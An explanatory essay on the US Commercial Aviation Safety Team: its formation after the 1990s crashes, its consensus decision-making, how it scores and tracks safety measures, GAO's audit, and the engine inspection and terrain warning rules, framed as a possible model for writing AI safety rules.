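# Joint government-industry safety teams in commercial aviation, and whether they are a model for AI

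## What the Commercial Aviation Safety Team is and why it was formed

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) is a voluntary partnership in the United States through which government agencies, airlines, aircraft manufacturers and unions jointly choose safety measures for airline flying. It cannot make rules. Its members study why airliners crash, agree on what could have prevented the crashes, and commit their own organisations to carrying out the measures they choose. The team was formed in 1997 and 1998 to cut the rate of fatal US airline accidents by 80 per cent in ten years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs the country's air traffic control, reported in *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) that fatality risk fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. It credited CAST together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. CAST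 and its sister teams have since moved into a newer structure, the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, according to *CAST Safety Enhancements*, a reference page on the team's measures.

### A low accident rate that had stopped falling

In 1959, US airlines had about 26 accidents that destroyed an aircraft for every million flights. That rate fell to around one or less in the 1960s, as jets with far more reliable engines replaced piston-engined aircraft, and it stayed there for thirty years, according to *Avoiding Aviation Gridlock and Reducing the Accident Rate* (1997). The report came from the National Civil Aviation Review Commission, which Congress created in 1996, and the Flight Safety Foundation reprinted its safety part in *A Safe Flight into the Next Millennium* (1998). The commission saw no "silver bullet" coming, no new technology that would improve safety as much as the jet engine had.

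A fatal accident rate is the number of accidents in which at least one person dies, divided by some measure of flying. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) put the US rate at 0.3 per million departures and described it as "low, but flat" over two decades. If the rate stays flat, the number of accidents rises with traffic, and US commercial aircraft flew 8 million hours in 1982 and nearly 18 million in 1999. *Aviation Safety* (2000), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, counted an average of six fatal commercial accidents a year in 1994–96 and projected nine a year by 2007. The projection assumed that the accident rate would stay the same and that traffic would grow as the FAA expected, by 4 per cent a year for large airlines and 3 per cent for small commuter ones. Cutting the rate by 80 per cent would reduce the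 nine accidents to about two.

A run of crashes made all this urgent. Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people, according to a count by Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst and longtime CAST participant, in AeroSafety World (2007). In 1996 alone, 380 people died in accidents involving large US airlines, the most in 11 years, as GAO reported in *Aviation Safety and Security* (1997). Most of them died in two crashes, TWA Flight 800 off Long Island and ValuJet Flight 592 in the Florida Everglades. The long-run accident rate was flat, but the crashes showed the public how many people could still die in a bad year.

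The safety studies of the 1990s produced over a thousand recommendations, according to GAO, but the accident rate hardly changed. At one FAA conference in January 1995, more than a thousand officials from government, industry and unions agreed on a goal of zero accidents and drew up 173 high-priority safety initiatives. FAA and industry officials told GAO that such efforts generally failed when one group did not coordinate with others that had important roles. Their explanation comes from interviews rather than a comparison of outcomes, but it fits how the work is divided. Manufacturers design the aircraft and write the recommended procedures, airlines train the crews and maintain the fleet, and government sets the rules and controls the traffic. A change in how pilots fly an approach to a runway can involve all three.

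### Two commissions and one target

President Clinton announced the White House commission, chaired by Vice President Al Gore, in July 1996, soon after the TWA crash. Its first report dealt with security. Its final report, dated 12 February 1997, recommended that government and industry set a national goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by a factor of five within ten years. To support this target, the commissioners cited experts at the FAA and NASA, which also does aviation research, who were confident that the industry could reach it with enough money and attention.

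The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security also wanted industry as a partner because it thought cooperation was quicker, and because it considered it neither realistic nor desirable for the FAA to secure safety through hands-on inspection in an industry growing so fast. In January 1997, Gore had announced that Boeing, working with government agencies, had a plan to modify the rudders on hundreds of its 737 airliners. The commission expected Boeing to finish many of the modifications before the government could have completed a rule requiring them. But it attached a condition: "Partnership does not mean that government gives up its authorities or responsibilities." If companies would not be partners, the government was to enforce the law in full.

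The congressional commission, led by Norman Mineta, a former congressman, reported in December 1997. Its 21 members included specialists in aircraft manufacturing, airline operations and airport management. They endorsed the 80 per cent target and asked the FAA to work with industry to rank the existing recommendations and turn them into one plan. They doubted that safety improvements would be broadly effective if enforcement remained the government's main tool. They wanted the FAA to seek consensus on priorities as far as possible, and to set the priorities itself where it could not readily get agreement.

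The government responded with Safer Skies, a programme that the Vice President, the Secretary of Transportation and the head of the FAA announced on 14 April 1998. Three steering committees, each with FAA and industry co-chairs, took on 16 safety problems in airline flying, general aviation (mostly private flying) and cabin safety. Only the airline committee, which became known as CAST, adopted the 80 per cent goal. The general aviation committee chose a target that GAO considered too easy, and the cabin committee set no numerical target.

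### From an industry team to a joint one

CAST began as an industry group, the Industry Safety Strategy Team. The Air Transport Association (the airlines' trade body), Boeing and the Air Line Pilots Association (a union) founded it in January 1997, a month before the White House commission's final report. The fullest account of what followed is Bozin's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*, an article he wrote soon after the events as the Air Transport Association's safety director. The founders accepted that the FAA mattered but decided to start with the private sector alone. They brought in Airbus, McDonnell Douglas, the engine makers General Electric and Pratt & Whitney, and the manufacturers' trade association. In December 1997 they published a list of priorities, the Commercial Aviation Safety Agenda.

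Four months later Safer Skies named six problems for airline flying: controlled flight into terrain (crews flying a working aircraft into the ground or water), loss of control, accidents on approach and landing, weather, runway incursions (an aircraft, vehicle or person creating a collision hazard on a runway) and engine failures that throw out broken parts. The industry agenda already covered all six. Bozin calls the similarity no coincidence, and says that by early 1998 FAA officials and the industry team were meeting to merge their efforts. The companies had a draft before the government joined, but they did not necessarily steer the choice. The FAA had done its own studies of terrain accidents and runway incursions, and anyone reading the accident record would have reached much the same list. GAO's auditors checked the list against 85 fatal commercial accidents from 1988 to 1997, found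 that the six problems accounted for about 79 per cent of them, and agreed that the programme was addressing the major problems.

In early 1998 the industry team renamed itself the Commercial Aviation Safety Strategy Team. By the middle of the year its members and the government had dropped the idea of cooperating as separate parties and created a single joint body, CAST. That autumn CAST wrote its charter and elected its first co-chairs, one from industry and one from government.

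This sequence explains why sources disagree about CAST's age. The FAA says it formed the team with industry in 1997, and a 2017 CAST presentation gives the same year, but CAST slides from 2016 give early 1998. The earlier date fits the industry-only team, and the later one fits the merger. Aviation Week's *Aviation Safety Strategy Team To Expand Membership* supports Bozin's order of events. It describes the renamed strategy team as still made up of industry experts, with FAA and NASA specialists about to join and the name about to change to CAST. Matthews conflicts with this order by having CAST direct its first joint analysis in autumn 1997. His early dates are hard to rely on, though, because he also has the team that planned the resulting measures finishing in the summer of 1998, months before the analysis it worked from was delivered. 1998 is therefore the better date for when government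 and industry began choosing measures together.

### Who sits on the team and how it decides

Members take part in CAST's decisions, and other organisations attend only as observers. The table is adapted from the 2017 Commercial Aviation Safety Team presentation, with its entries regrouped by type of organisation.

| | Members | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines and airports | Airlines for America (the renamed Air Transport Association), Regional Airline Association, National Air Carrier Association, Airports Council International | International Air Transport Association |
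| Manufacturers | Boeing, Airbus, General Electric (also for Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce), Aerospace Industries Association | None |
| Unions | Air Line Pilots Association, Coalition of Airline Pilots Associations, National Air Traffic Controllers Association | None |
| Government and intergovernmental bodies | FAA, NASA, Department of Defense, Transport Canada | National Transportation Safety Board, European Aviation Safety Agency, International Civil Aviation Organization |
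| Other | Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit body | None |

Some participants' status has changed over the years. The air traffic controllers' union started as an observer and later became a member, while the European regulators went from member to observer. Flight attendants' unions appear as observers in AeroSafety World's 2007 list and in Commercial Aviation Safety Team slides from about the same time. None of the published lists includes a passengers' or victims' group, although the White House commission had heard from victims' families at its public meetings.

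CAST decides by consensus, and its members' commitments are voluntary. They still have some force because each member sends senior officials with the authority to commit their organisation to specific actions. Once the team reaches agreement, every member is expected to support it. In return, members can raise any issue and expect the others to keep their opinions private, and nobody may pass on sensitive data without the owner's consent. This confidentiality probably makes discussion franker, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to learn which measures the members argued over and dropped.

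According to GAO's review, CAST approves a measure in two stages. Members first take the general idea back to their own organisations, which may ask for changes, and any organisation that would have to act tentatively agrees to pay its share. A joint team then writes a detailed plan, and CAST gives final approval only after members have gone back to their organisations for firm commitments of money and staff. An organisation can therefore stop or weaken a measure that depends on its money or staff. This is a drawback of working by consensus, but an approved measure should already have people assigned to carry it out.

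The word "should" matters for the government's commitments as well as the companies'. In 2000 some participants were sceptical that the FAA could or would pay for what it had agreed to. CAST's government co-chair told the auditors that an internal FAA council reviewed measures again after approval and could modify them. In one case the FAA agreed to develop more precise landing approaches for airports, found it could not do them all in the time planned, and went back to the team to work out which airports should come first.

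### What each body can require

Outside CAST, the FAA has far more power than the companies it regulates. It writes detailed standards for everyone who designs, builds, repairs or flies an aircraft, and it can stop a flight or ground an airline's whole fleet until it is satisfied that the airline will meet them. The review commission stressed, in text reprinted by the Flight Safety Foundation, that these standards are minimums and that airlines and manufacturers typically exceed them. A voluntary team has most to offer on safety measures that go beyond those minimums.

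The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and recommends changes, but cannot order them. Still, the New York City Bar's *Report on Aviation Safety*, using figures from the 1990s, reported that over 80 per cent of the board's recommendations were adopted in some form. The board is an observer at CAST, so it can follow the discussion, but CAST can reach consensus without its agreement.

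CAST cannot require anything, and an airline may decline one of its measures if no FAA rule demands it. But since March 2018, every scheduled US airline has had to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and addressing hazards in its own operation. FAA inspectors now check whether that process takes account of the risks CAST has identified, and the FAA says they may increase their surveillance of an airline that has not evaluated those risks. The airline therefore has to consider each risk, though it may choose a different way to address it. If CAST's members cannot agree, the FAA can still write a rule, as the review commission intended when it told the agency to make the choice itself.

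### Insiders, outsiders and the question for AI

Three terms help to compare cases like this one. An insider is an organisation that builds or operates the technology being made safer, such as Boeing or an airline. An outsider is a person or body that does neither, such as a legislature, a victims' group or an independent investigator like the NTSB. Joint authorship means that insiders and government choose safety measures together, by consensus, as CAST does. Pilots' unions count as insiders because their members fly the aircraft, even though the unions own none. The FAA is harder to classify because it regulates the airlines but also runs the air traffic control system, whose failings CAST may need to discuss.

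People disagree about who should write the safety rules for the most capable AI systems. Some hold that the rules must come from frontier developers, the companies that build those systems. Others hold that people who do not build them, such as legislators, regulators and independent researchers, can write the rules. CAST fits neither position, because companies and the government wrote its safety measures together and the government did not impose them. The question is whether its record shows that joint authorship works, under what conditions, and whether those conditions hold for AI.

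## How the team chooses measures, shown on jet engine inspections

By 2008, CAST's study teams had described more than 450 problems that contribute to airline accidents and proposed more than 900 ways to deal with them, which CAST calls interventions. The plan CAST had adopted by then contained 70 measures. Members had completed 47 of them and were working on the other 23, according to Commercial Aviation Safety Team slides. A measure becomes a safety enhancement once CAST has adopted it and organisations have committed to carrying it out. One safety enhancement can combine many interventions, and different teams sometimes proposed the same thing, so the cut from 900 to 70 was less severe than it looks. But the members still had to leave things out, and they needed a way of choosing that airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA would all accept.

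The joint safety team splits its work among three kinds of subteam. An analysis team works out why a type of accident happens and what could have prevented it. An implementation team judges which of the resulting ideas are feasible and plans how to carry them out. Both disband when they finish. A permanent measurement team estimates how much risk each measure should remove and tracks the measure's progress.

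### The prototype: cracks in engine disks

The procedure grew out of work on jet engines. An engine contains disks that spin at high speed, and a small crack in one can grow until the disk breaks apart. In an uncontained failure, the pieces fly out of the engine and can hit the rest of the aircraft. During the 1990s the Aerospace Industries Association, the manufacturers' trade body, began a large study of engine safety problems that included these failures. An industry group working on uncontained failures had also developed a method of gathering safety data, using case studies to find root causes, and then judging whether each proposed remedy was feasible. The FAA invited that group into Safer Skies in 1998, and GAO reported that the joint government and industry team on engine failures developed the prototype for the teams that followed.

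The data indicated that cracked disks were the main cause, so the team chose more thorough disk inspections as its main measure. Starting in April 1999, the FAA issued a series of airworthiness directives, which airlines must obey. Whenever mechanics took an engine apart for overhaul or maintenance, they now had to do extra, more detailed checks of the high-speed rotating parts for cracks and other irregularities. FAA engine staff told GAO that the directives affected more than 90 per cent of the jet engines in use at US airlines.

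The engine case is only partly an example of voluntary safety work. Manufacturers and government chose the measure together, but the FAA legally required airlines to carry it out. Airlines had to do the inspections even if they had taken no part in the team's discussions or disliked the result.

The team also had to decide how to measure whether the inspections worked. It chose to count precursors, events that typically come before a type of accident but often happen without causing one. Fatal accidents were too rare to be a useful measure. Engine failures of this kind had caused only two of the 85 fatal US commercial accidents between 1988 and 1997, so several years could pass without another one even if the inspections achieved nothing. Uncontained failures with severe or serious consequences were more frequent, happening 11 times between 1992 and 1998, or about 0.9 times per 10 million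 departures. The team aimed to halve that rate by 2007.

The table is adapted from one that GAO drew up with the help of FAA staff on the engine team.

| | Baseline, 1992–98 | 2007 without the new inspections | 2007 with the new inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or serious failures per 10 million departures | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Severe or serious failures per year | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Cracks found in disks | No data | No data | 1 per 25,000 inspections (estimate) |

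The yearly count falls by less than the rate because traffic grows. The projection used Boeing data in which annual departures grow from 16 million in 1998 to 22 million in 2007. At the old rate, 22 million departures would produce about two severe or serious failures a year. Halving the rate would reduce that to one, compared with the 1.5 a year the industry was already having.

Neither measure can quickly show whether the inspections work. FAA engine staff thought that each crack found probably prevented a failure that could have been severe or serious. But no data existed on how many disk inspections mechanics had done under the old requirements, so nobody could work out how often those inspections had found cracks. If mechanics found many cracks after 1999, the new inspections might have been finding cracks that the old ones missed, or cracks might have been common all along. The failure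 rate is a better test, but a slow one. If failures happen at random and the true average stays at two a year, about 40 per cent of years will have one failure or none, so one good year would prove very little. GAO expected that two to five years could pass before anyone could judge the inspections.

CAST's 2008 slides list the engine work as complete. "Complete" refers to the actions that organisations had agreed to take, not to whether the failure rate had reached 0.45. Even full success could have contributed only a little to CAST's overall goal, since two accidents out of 85 is about 2 per cent. CAST included engine failures because a single failure could kill many people, they were more frequent in the United States than worldwide, and work on them had already begun.

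### From accident reports to a list of ideas

Engine failures were an easy case in that they had a dominant physical cause and one measure addressed it. When a crew flies a working aircraft into a hillside, the causes usually include decisions by several people as well as the equipment they had.

According to AeroSafety World, the analysis team for these terrain accidents chose ten that investigators in several countries had documented well. For each accident, the team wrote a detailed sequence of events, covering what the pilots and air traffic controllers did and any equipment that failed. It then marked each problem, including failures to act and some problems that the original accident report had not made explicit. The team asked why each problem had happened and what could have prevented it, and came up with 106 possible interventions.

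A process guide from the JHSAT, a helicopter safety team that adapted methods from Boeing and CAST, describes how analysts list the problems in each accident and then match them to standard problem statements. Two investigators may describe the same mistake in different words, and the standard statements help the team recognize the match. After this step, the analysts propose interventions and score them, and a peer review follows.

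The resulting interventions vary widely. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Accident Reduction (ALAR) Joint Safety Implementation Team (JSIT)* (2001), which records how one implementation team worked through its list, contains 192 of them. One is for manufacturers to develop a system that returns an aircraft to a normal attitude when the pilot pushes a single button. Another is for airlines to give crews rest periods during flights, and a third is for air traffic services to choose runways using the most current wind data. Most interventions name the type of organisation that would have to act, so an airline or a manufacturer can see early what the others want from it.

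The analysis team then rates each intervention's effectiveness from 0 to 6, based on how well it would have prevented the accidents in the study. It ignores cost and whether the FAA would need to write a new rule. CAST's first analysis team also considered feasibility, but CAST moved that question to the implementation team when it settled the procedure. Otherwise, experts could drop a measure as unaffordable before rating it, and there might be no record of how much good they thought it would do.

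CAST kept the two steps apart for at least a decade. In 2011, when an analysis team finished studying crews who had lost track of their aircraft's attitude or energy, CAST set up a separate implementation team to assess whether its proposals were feasible, according to a later CAST report. For some other topics, CAST has used a single team for both jobs. *CAST Reports*, CAST's list of its public studies, includes two combined analysis and implementation reports from February 2015.

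### Scoring what is feasible

The implementation team considers six things:

- **Cost:** whether anyone can pay for the measure.
- **Time:** whether organisations can carry it out by the deadline.
- **Rules:** whether it can go ahead without a lengthy regulatory process.
- **Technology:** whether it is technically possible.
- **Operations:** whether it would work in daily flying and fit into the wider aviation system.
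- **Politics:** whether people would accept it.

GAO called the last of these political feasibility. Matthews, writing in AeroSafety World, called it "sociological" and defined it as acceptability to the public. The two descriptions could lead to different scores, because the public might welcome a measure that an airline or a member of Congress would fight.

The approach and landing team shows how the scoring worked. It began with the 192 interventions. The analysis team had rated 171 of them for effectiveness, giving eight a zero, and had left 21 unrated as possible research topics or additions to other plans. The implementation team sorted all 192 into 20 projects with common themes, such as flight crew training or aircraft design. Groups of three or four members with the right expertise then assessed the feasibility of each intervention in their project and averaged their assessments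 into a value from 1 to 3. The whole team reviewed the numbers and changed some to reach consensus.

The final score was a simple product:

**priority = effectiveness (0 to 6) × feasibility (1 to 3)**

The highest possible score is 18. The team sorted the interventions by score and set a cut-off at 5.1. Any project with at least one intervention at that score or higher became a high priority, and 13 of the 20 projects qualified. The team that had worked on terrain accidents or another FAA programme had already covered six of these, which left seven. One of the seven overlapped with other projects and one needed more research, so CAST approved five: aircraft design, flight crew training, flight deck equipment, maintenance procedures and airline safety culture.

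Multiplying the two ratings gives feasibility a lot of influence. A measure that scores 5 out of 6 for effectiveness but the lowest possible 1 for feasibility has a product of 5.0 and misses the cut-off. A measure with an effectiveness of only 1.7 passes if its feasibility is a perfect 3, even though the team's colour coding marked any effectiveness below 2 in red. Multiplying is a sensible way to find measures that organisations can carry out soon, which CAST needed with a ten-year deadline, but a poor way to find difficult measures that would prevent more accidents. The team knew about this problem for research, and took care not to discard research ideas just because they scored badly in the short term.

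The question about rules looks like a bias against regulation, since a measure that needs a new rule gets a lower score. How much lower depends on how the measure does on the other counts. If the six counts carry equal weight, a measure with the lowest mark on rules and the top mark on the other five has an average feasibility of 2.67 instead of 3, which cuts its score by only 11 per cent. But new rules often take time and meet opposition. A measure with the lowest mark on rules, time and politics has an average of 2, which cuts its score by a third.

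The people giving the scores also had interests in the outcome. Of the 22 members listed for the approach and landing team, 12 worked for the FAA. The other ten came from airlines and their trade body, pilots' unions, Boeing, Airbus and the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for aviation. Airlines and manufacturers know best what a change would cost them, but they also have a reason to make it sound expensive. The separate effectiveness rating limits the effect of this bias, because a company on the implementation team can talk down the feasibility of a strong measure but cannot lower its effectiveness rating.

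It also helps that CAST required the implementation team to explain what it had done with every intervention, and that the team asked CAST to treat its report as a public document. The report's appendices list all 192 interventions with their scores, so an outsider can find out which ones scored below the cutoff, but not who argued against them. CAST is therefore less confidential than its meeting rules suggest. The team also noted that other organisations were already working on most of the interventions it had not selected.

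### Plans with names and dates

CAST had to approve a detailed plan for each project. From the approach and landing projects onwards, each plan named one organisation to coordinate the project and another to complete each part of it.

The plan for flight crew training shows how much a voluntary team can ask of airlines. CAST wanted them to train pilots in stabilised approaches, in which the aircraft descends towards the runway on a steady path at a steady speed, and in recovering from unusual attitudes. The airlines' trade body was to produce a training guide by June 2001. In August the FAA would send out a bulletin "strongly recommending" that airlines cover the topics. By October it would find out which airlines did not, and in August 2002 it would check again. None of these steps required a new rule, and airlines could refuse.

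The maintenance project is less impressive. Three of its four actions were pieces of FAA guidance with completion dates between March 1997 and April 1998, according to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) report. CAST did not set up its approach and landing analysis team until the summer of 1998. The fourth action, due in March 2001, was a check by the airlines' own safety directors that people were following the guidance. The project's stated purpose was to re-emphasise existing rules and procedures, which may well have been worth doing. But because CAST's plan includes work that the FAA had finished before CAST studied the problem, the number of completed measures is a poor guide to how much the team itself changed.

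### Adding up measures without counting accidents twice

Two measures can prevent the same accident. A warning device or better training might save a crew descending towards a mountain, but if both work, only one accident has been prevented. CAST therefore needed a way to combine the effects of its measures, and this became the measurement team's job.

The measurement team starts with a list of past accidents, originally those from 1987 to 1996, and scores each one for severity. It then estimates how much each measure would have reduced the risk of each accident. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how these estimates combine.

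Suppose measure A is a device that removes 60 per cent of the risk of one type of accident on any aircraft that has it, and airlines fit it to 90 per cent of the fleet. If the remaining aircraft are no more dangerous than the rest, A removes 0.60 × 0.90 = 54 per cent of that type's risk, and 46 per cent remains. Measure B is a training course that removes 20 per cent of whatever risk remains. That is 20 per cent of 46, or about 9 percentage points. Together they remove about 63 per cent:

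**1 − (1 − 0.54) × (1 − 0.20) = 0.632**

Adding 54 and 20 would give 74 per cent, which is too high because it counts some accidents twice. The next step is to calculate the effect on total fatality risk. If this type of accident makes up 30 per cent of that risk, the total falls by 0.632 × 0.30, or about 19 per cent. Even if airlines eliminated this type of accident, total risk would fall by only 30 per cent, so no team working on one problem could have come close to CAST's 80 per cent goal.

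The calculation assumes that training works equally well on accidents the device would have prevented and on those it would have missed. B adds more than 9 points if the training helps mostly where the device fails, and much less if it helps only where the device would have given a warning anyway. Nobody can observe this overlap directly, because it concerns accidents that did not happen, so the estimates rely on expert judgement.

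The forecasts also depend on whether organisations do what they promised. If airlines fitted measure A to every aircraft, the combined reduction would be 68 per cent instead of 63. In 2001 the approach and landing team's forecasts assumed that every project would be completed in full. Even so, its charts showed that its five projects would prevent no more than a quarter of US approach and landing accidents, or half when combined with the terrain projects.

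Before committing money to a measure, CAST used the measurement team's estimates to compare the measure's cost with the risk it would remove. CAST called this test "return on safety". AeroSafety World reported that CAST estimated its plan would cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years and reduce the cost of accidents by more than $670 million a year. Matthews wrote that the proposals CAST left unfunded would have been prohibitively expensive and added little safety. If the experts overestimated how many accidents the plan would prevent, they also overestimated the savings.

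### What GAO found in 2000

GAO reviewed the procedure between August 1999 and June 2000, when only the engine and terrain teams had airline safety measures under way. It found that the procedure was reasonable and had allowed the FAA and industry to agree on what to do.

Teams reached consensus fastest on problems that others had already researched. Before CAST's terrain team started, the Flight Safety Foundation had examined more than 250 accidents and incidents, developed training materials and made recommendations. The terrain team checked its small sample of ten cases against earlier studies and found similar causes and remedies. FAA participants also told the auditors that starting with familiar problems let members get comfortable with the method before they moved on to harder ones. But this order delayed work on loss of control, which the FAA had identified as the largest single cause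 of fatal accidents for US operators. That work began only in September 1999, 17 months after the announcement of Safer Skies.

Earlier studies of terrain and landing accidents had recommended many of the measures CAST adopted, so CAST's early contribution was mostly getting the organisations that would have to carry them out to agree and commit to them. That made it especially important to check whether they kept their commitments.

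GAO was much more critical of how CAST tracked progress. The FAA and industry had started on the engine inspections and some terrain measures before CAST had any tracking system. CAST asked a working group to design one in September 1999, and the group presented its proposal for a measurement team in January 2000. The proposal was for a high-level progress report that would not intrude on the internal planning of the organisations doing the work, and it did not include detailed milestones or the names of the people responsible. A revised version in June 2000 still lacked key information about major commitments and deadlines.

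The auditors had reasons not to rely on the FAA's promises. They had earlier reviewed 256 aviation safety recommendations, most of which the FAA had agreed with, and found that it had carried out 64 per cent of them. They also found that only one of the five Safer Skies teams with measures under way, the engine team, had an adequate way to tell whether its measure was working.

The FAA and its parent department agreed that CAST needed to track its measures, but disagreed with GAO about the level of detail. They expected each organisation to keep its own detailed plan and thought it unrealistic for a joint committee to review them all. They also said the revised system already gave better information about major commitments. GAO accepted that the details belonged with the organisations, but answered that CAST could not be sure of anything without basic information on who would deliver what,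 and when.

Both had a point. Members may be less willing to volunteer if the team audits their internal plans. But an organisation that has fallen behind has the least reason to report it, and a summary without dates makes the delay easy to hide. The GAO request was also modest, because a list of deliverables, deadlines and responsible organisations would reveal little about how a company runs its business.

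The auditors also wanted criteria for moving funds if a later team found a measure that would save more lives than one already under way. The FAA and its parent department rejected this recommendation, but the auditors kept it in their report.

CAST later moved closer to the auditors' position on both issues. By May 2001 its plans named the responsible organisations and gave completion dates, and the coordinating organisation had to check progress at agreed milestones and report to the measurement team. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team report attributes this change to advice from the terrain implementation team and does not mention the audit. The measurement team's role also grew. In 2000 its main task was to track progress, but in 2007 Matthews described its primary purpose as developing a method to rank projects from different teams, because CAST had realised that the projects would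 compete for the same resources.

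## Terrain warnings and runway incursions

CAST's terrain team issued its final report in June 2000. Its most important measure was a device that warns pilots when they are flying towards high ground. Airlines had already fitted the device to about 4,000 aircraft by the end of 1999, according to GAO, and the FAA had made it compulsory in March 2000. Work on runway incursions went much worse. The FAA agreed with outside investigators about what it needed to do but did much of it late, and the number of incursions rose every year from 1993 to 1998.

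### The old alarm and the new one

In 1974 the FAA required large US airliners to carry a ground proximity warning system. The system uses a radio altimeter, which bounces radio waves off the ground to measure the aircraft's height above the terrain directly below. An alarm sounds if the aircraft descends too fast for its height, sinks after take-off, or comes close to the ground before the crew have set the landing gear and flaps for landing.

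Because the altimeter points down, the alarm cannot detect the ground ahead. If an aircraft flies level along a valley towards a steep ridge, its height above the ground is safe until it reaches the slope. The alarm also becomes less sensitive once the gear and flaps are set for landing, because an aircraft about to land is supposed to be near the ground. A crew descending towards a hill short of the runway may then get little or no warning.

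The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000), the rule that made the newer device compulsory, reports that the older alarm typically sounded 20 seconds or less before impact, and that studies found pilot and aircraft together needed 12 to 15 seconds on average to avoid the ground. Even a full 20 seconds therefore left only 5 to 8 seconds to spare. At 240 knots, an aircraft covers about 1.3 nautical miles in 20 seconds and 1 nautical mile in 15.

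The newer terrain awareness and warning system stores a digital map of the ground and compares it with the aircraft's position and path. The first version the FAA approved gives one alert about 60 seconds before a possible impact and another at about 30 seconds. It also keeps working when the aircraft is set up to land. It calculates a minimum safe height that increases with distance from the nearest runway, and warns the crew if the aircraft goes below that height. The airliner version also keeps all the functions of the older alarm. The Air Line Pilots Association had asked for such a backup in case the map or the aircraft's calculated position was wrong.

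Warning crews earlier can cause more false alarms, and if there are too many, crews begin to ignore the alarm or are tempted to switch it off. The manufacturer studied real accidents and chose warning times of 60 and 30 seconds as a compromise between early warning and false alarms. One commenter on the rule wanted every system to give at least 30 seconds of warning, but the FAA expected a minimum of only 20.

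The new system's terrain display may be more useful than its alarm. The Volpe Center, a research centre in the Department of Transportation, studied past airline accidents for the FAA and concluded that the system would have prevented them mainly through the display. The display shows the surrounding terrain all the time, so crews would have turned away long before any alarm sounded. The NTSB worried that pilots might start to navigate by the display, and wanted designers to prevent this rather than leave it to training. The FAA instead relied on training and instructions in the flight manual.

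### How the new system reached the airlines

In 1993 the Flight Safety Foundation led an international task force on these accidents, which were then the most common kind of fatal airline crash worldwide. The task force aimed to halve them by 1998. Many parts of the industry participated, but the FAA was little involved at first. CAST's terrain team later built on the foundation's recommendations and training materials.

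On 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a ridge while approaching Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The aircraft carried the older alarm, as the rules required, but it did not sound in time for the crew to clear the mountain. The NTSB then recommended that the FAA examine the new map-based equipment and, if it proved effective, require it on all airliners. Better terrain mapping had made such equipment possible, and the manufacturer AlliedSignal was already developing it. Because of the NTSB's recommendation, the FAA had to say publicly whether it would require the equipment.

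The FAA asked the Volpe Center to test the idea against past crashes. In two studies, the centre estimated that the new system could have prevented 95 to 100 per cent of the accidents it examined. One study covered 44 crashes of turbine aircraft outside airline service, and most of these aircraft had no warning system. The older alarm could have prevented 33 of the crashes and the new one 42. Much of the possible gain in business flying would therefore have come from having any alarm at all. Airlines already had the older alarm, so the improved technology mattered more for them.

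These are estimates of what crews would have done with a warning they never received. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, objected that nobody knew the crews' state of mind or whether they would have responded correctly and in time. That is a reasonable objection to the exact percentages, but it does less damage to the comparison between the two systems, because a crew with 60 seconds of warning can be slow or confused for much longer than a crew with 20 and still respond in time.

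Before any rule required it, members of the Air Transport Association, the big airlines' trade body, announced that they would fit the system to their existing aircraft and order new ones with it installed. By mid-1999 nearly half of the US airline fleet, 3,338 aircraft out of 6,907, had the system or had it on order. The table is adapted from the FAA's economic analysis. Its last column shows how many accidents the new system would have prevented that an up-to-date version of the old alarm would not.

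| | Aircraft in the airline fleet | Fitted or on order, mid-1999 | Extra accidents prevented per million flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jets | 5,362 | 3,173 (59 per cent) | 0.038 |
| Turboprops | 1,545 | 165 (11 per cent) | 0.118 |

Turboprops, the propeller aircraft that mostly fly regional routes, had about three times as much to gain per hour of flying, but their operators had bought far fewer systems. The threefold difference is rough because it is based on only four jet accidents and two turboprop accidents. The gap in installations is not in doubt, and cost probably explains part of it, since a turboprop is worth less than a large jet and carries fewer passengers to pay for new equipment.

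It is also unclear how voluntary the early purchases were. The NTSB had asked for a requirement in 1996, and the FAA published its proposed rule in August 1998, so an airline that bought the system in 1999 knew it would probably have to buy it anyway. The Air Transport Association asked the FAA to confirm that equipment installed before the final rule would count as compliant, which suggests that its members had the rule in mind. The FAA still treated these purchases as the industry's own decision and left them out of its estimates of the rule's costs and benefits. The airlines moved faster than the rule required, but a credible prospect of regulation may have helped them decide.

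### What the rule added

The rule applied to turbine-powered aeroplanes with six or more passenger seats, and to every turbine-powered airliner regardless of seat count. New aircraft needed the system from March 2002 and existing ones by 29 March 2005. After allowing for aircraft that airlines would soon retire, the FAA expected the rule to affect 2,709 airliners already in service whose owners had not volunteered to install the system. It estimated the benefits for airlines at $494 million and the costs at $151 million.

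Adoption depended even more on the rule outside the airlines. The FAA estimated that about 12,000 business and other private turbine aircraft would have to comply, but just over 160 systems had been ordered for new aircraft of this type.

Many of these owners objected. The FAA received more than 200 comments, about half from people involved in parachuting, who argued that skydiving flights take place in clear weather near the home airfield. The FAA agreed and exempted those flights. Manufacturers of private aircraft said that fitting the system to an existing aircraft could cost as much as $141,163. The FAA accepted that its estimate had been too low and allowed smaller aircraft to use a simpler version without the terrain display. It estimated that installing that version in an existing small charter aircraft would cost $12,500.

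Piedmont Airlines and US Airways asked the FAA to exempt turboprops because many had only recently received the older alarm. Northwest Airlines wanted an exemption for aircraft it planned to retire before 2008. The FAA refused both requests, and told Northwest that another operator might buy the retired aircraft and keep flying them.

The National Business Aviation Association, which represents companies that fly their own aircraft, asked for a full exemption for private operations and did not get it. Two days after the final rule came out, NBAA (2000) complained that the rule "seems to ignore the excellent safety record of business aviation".

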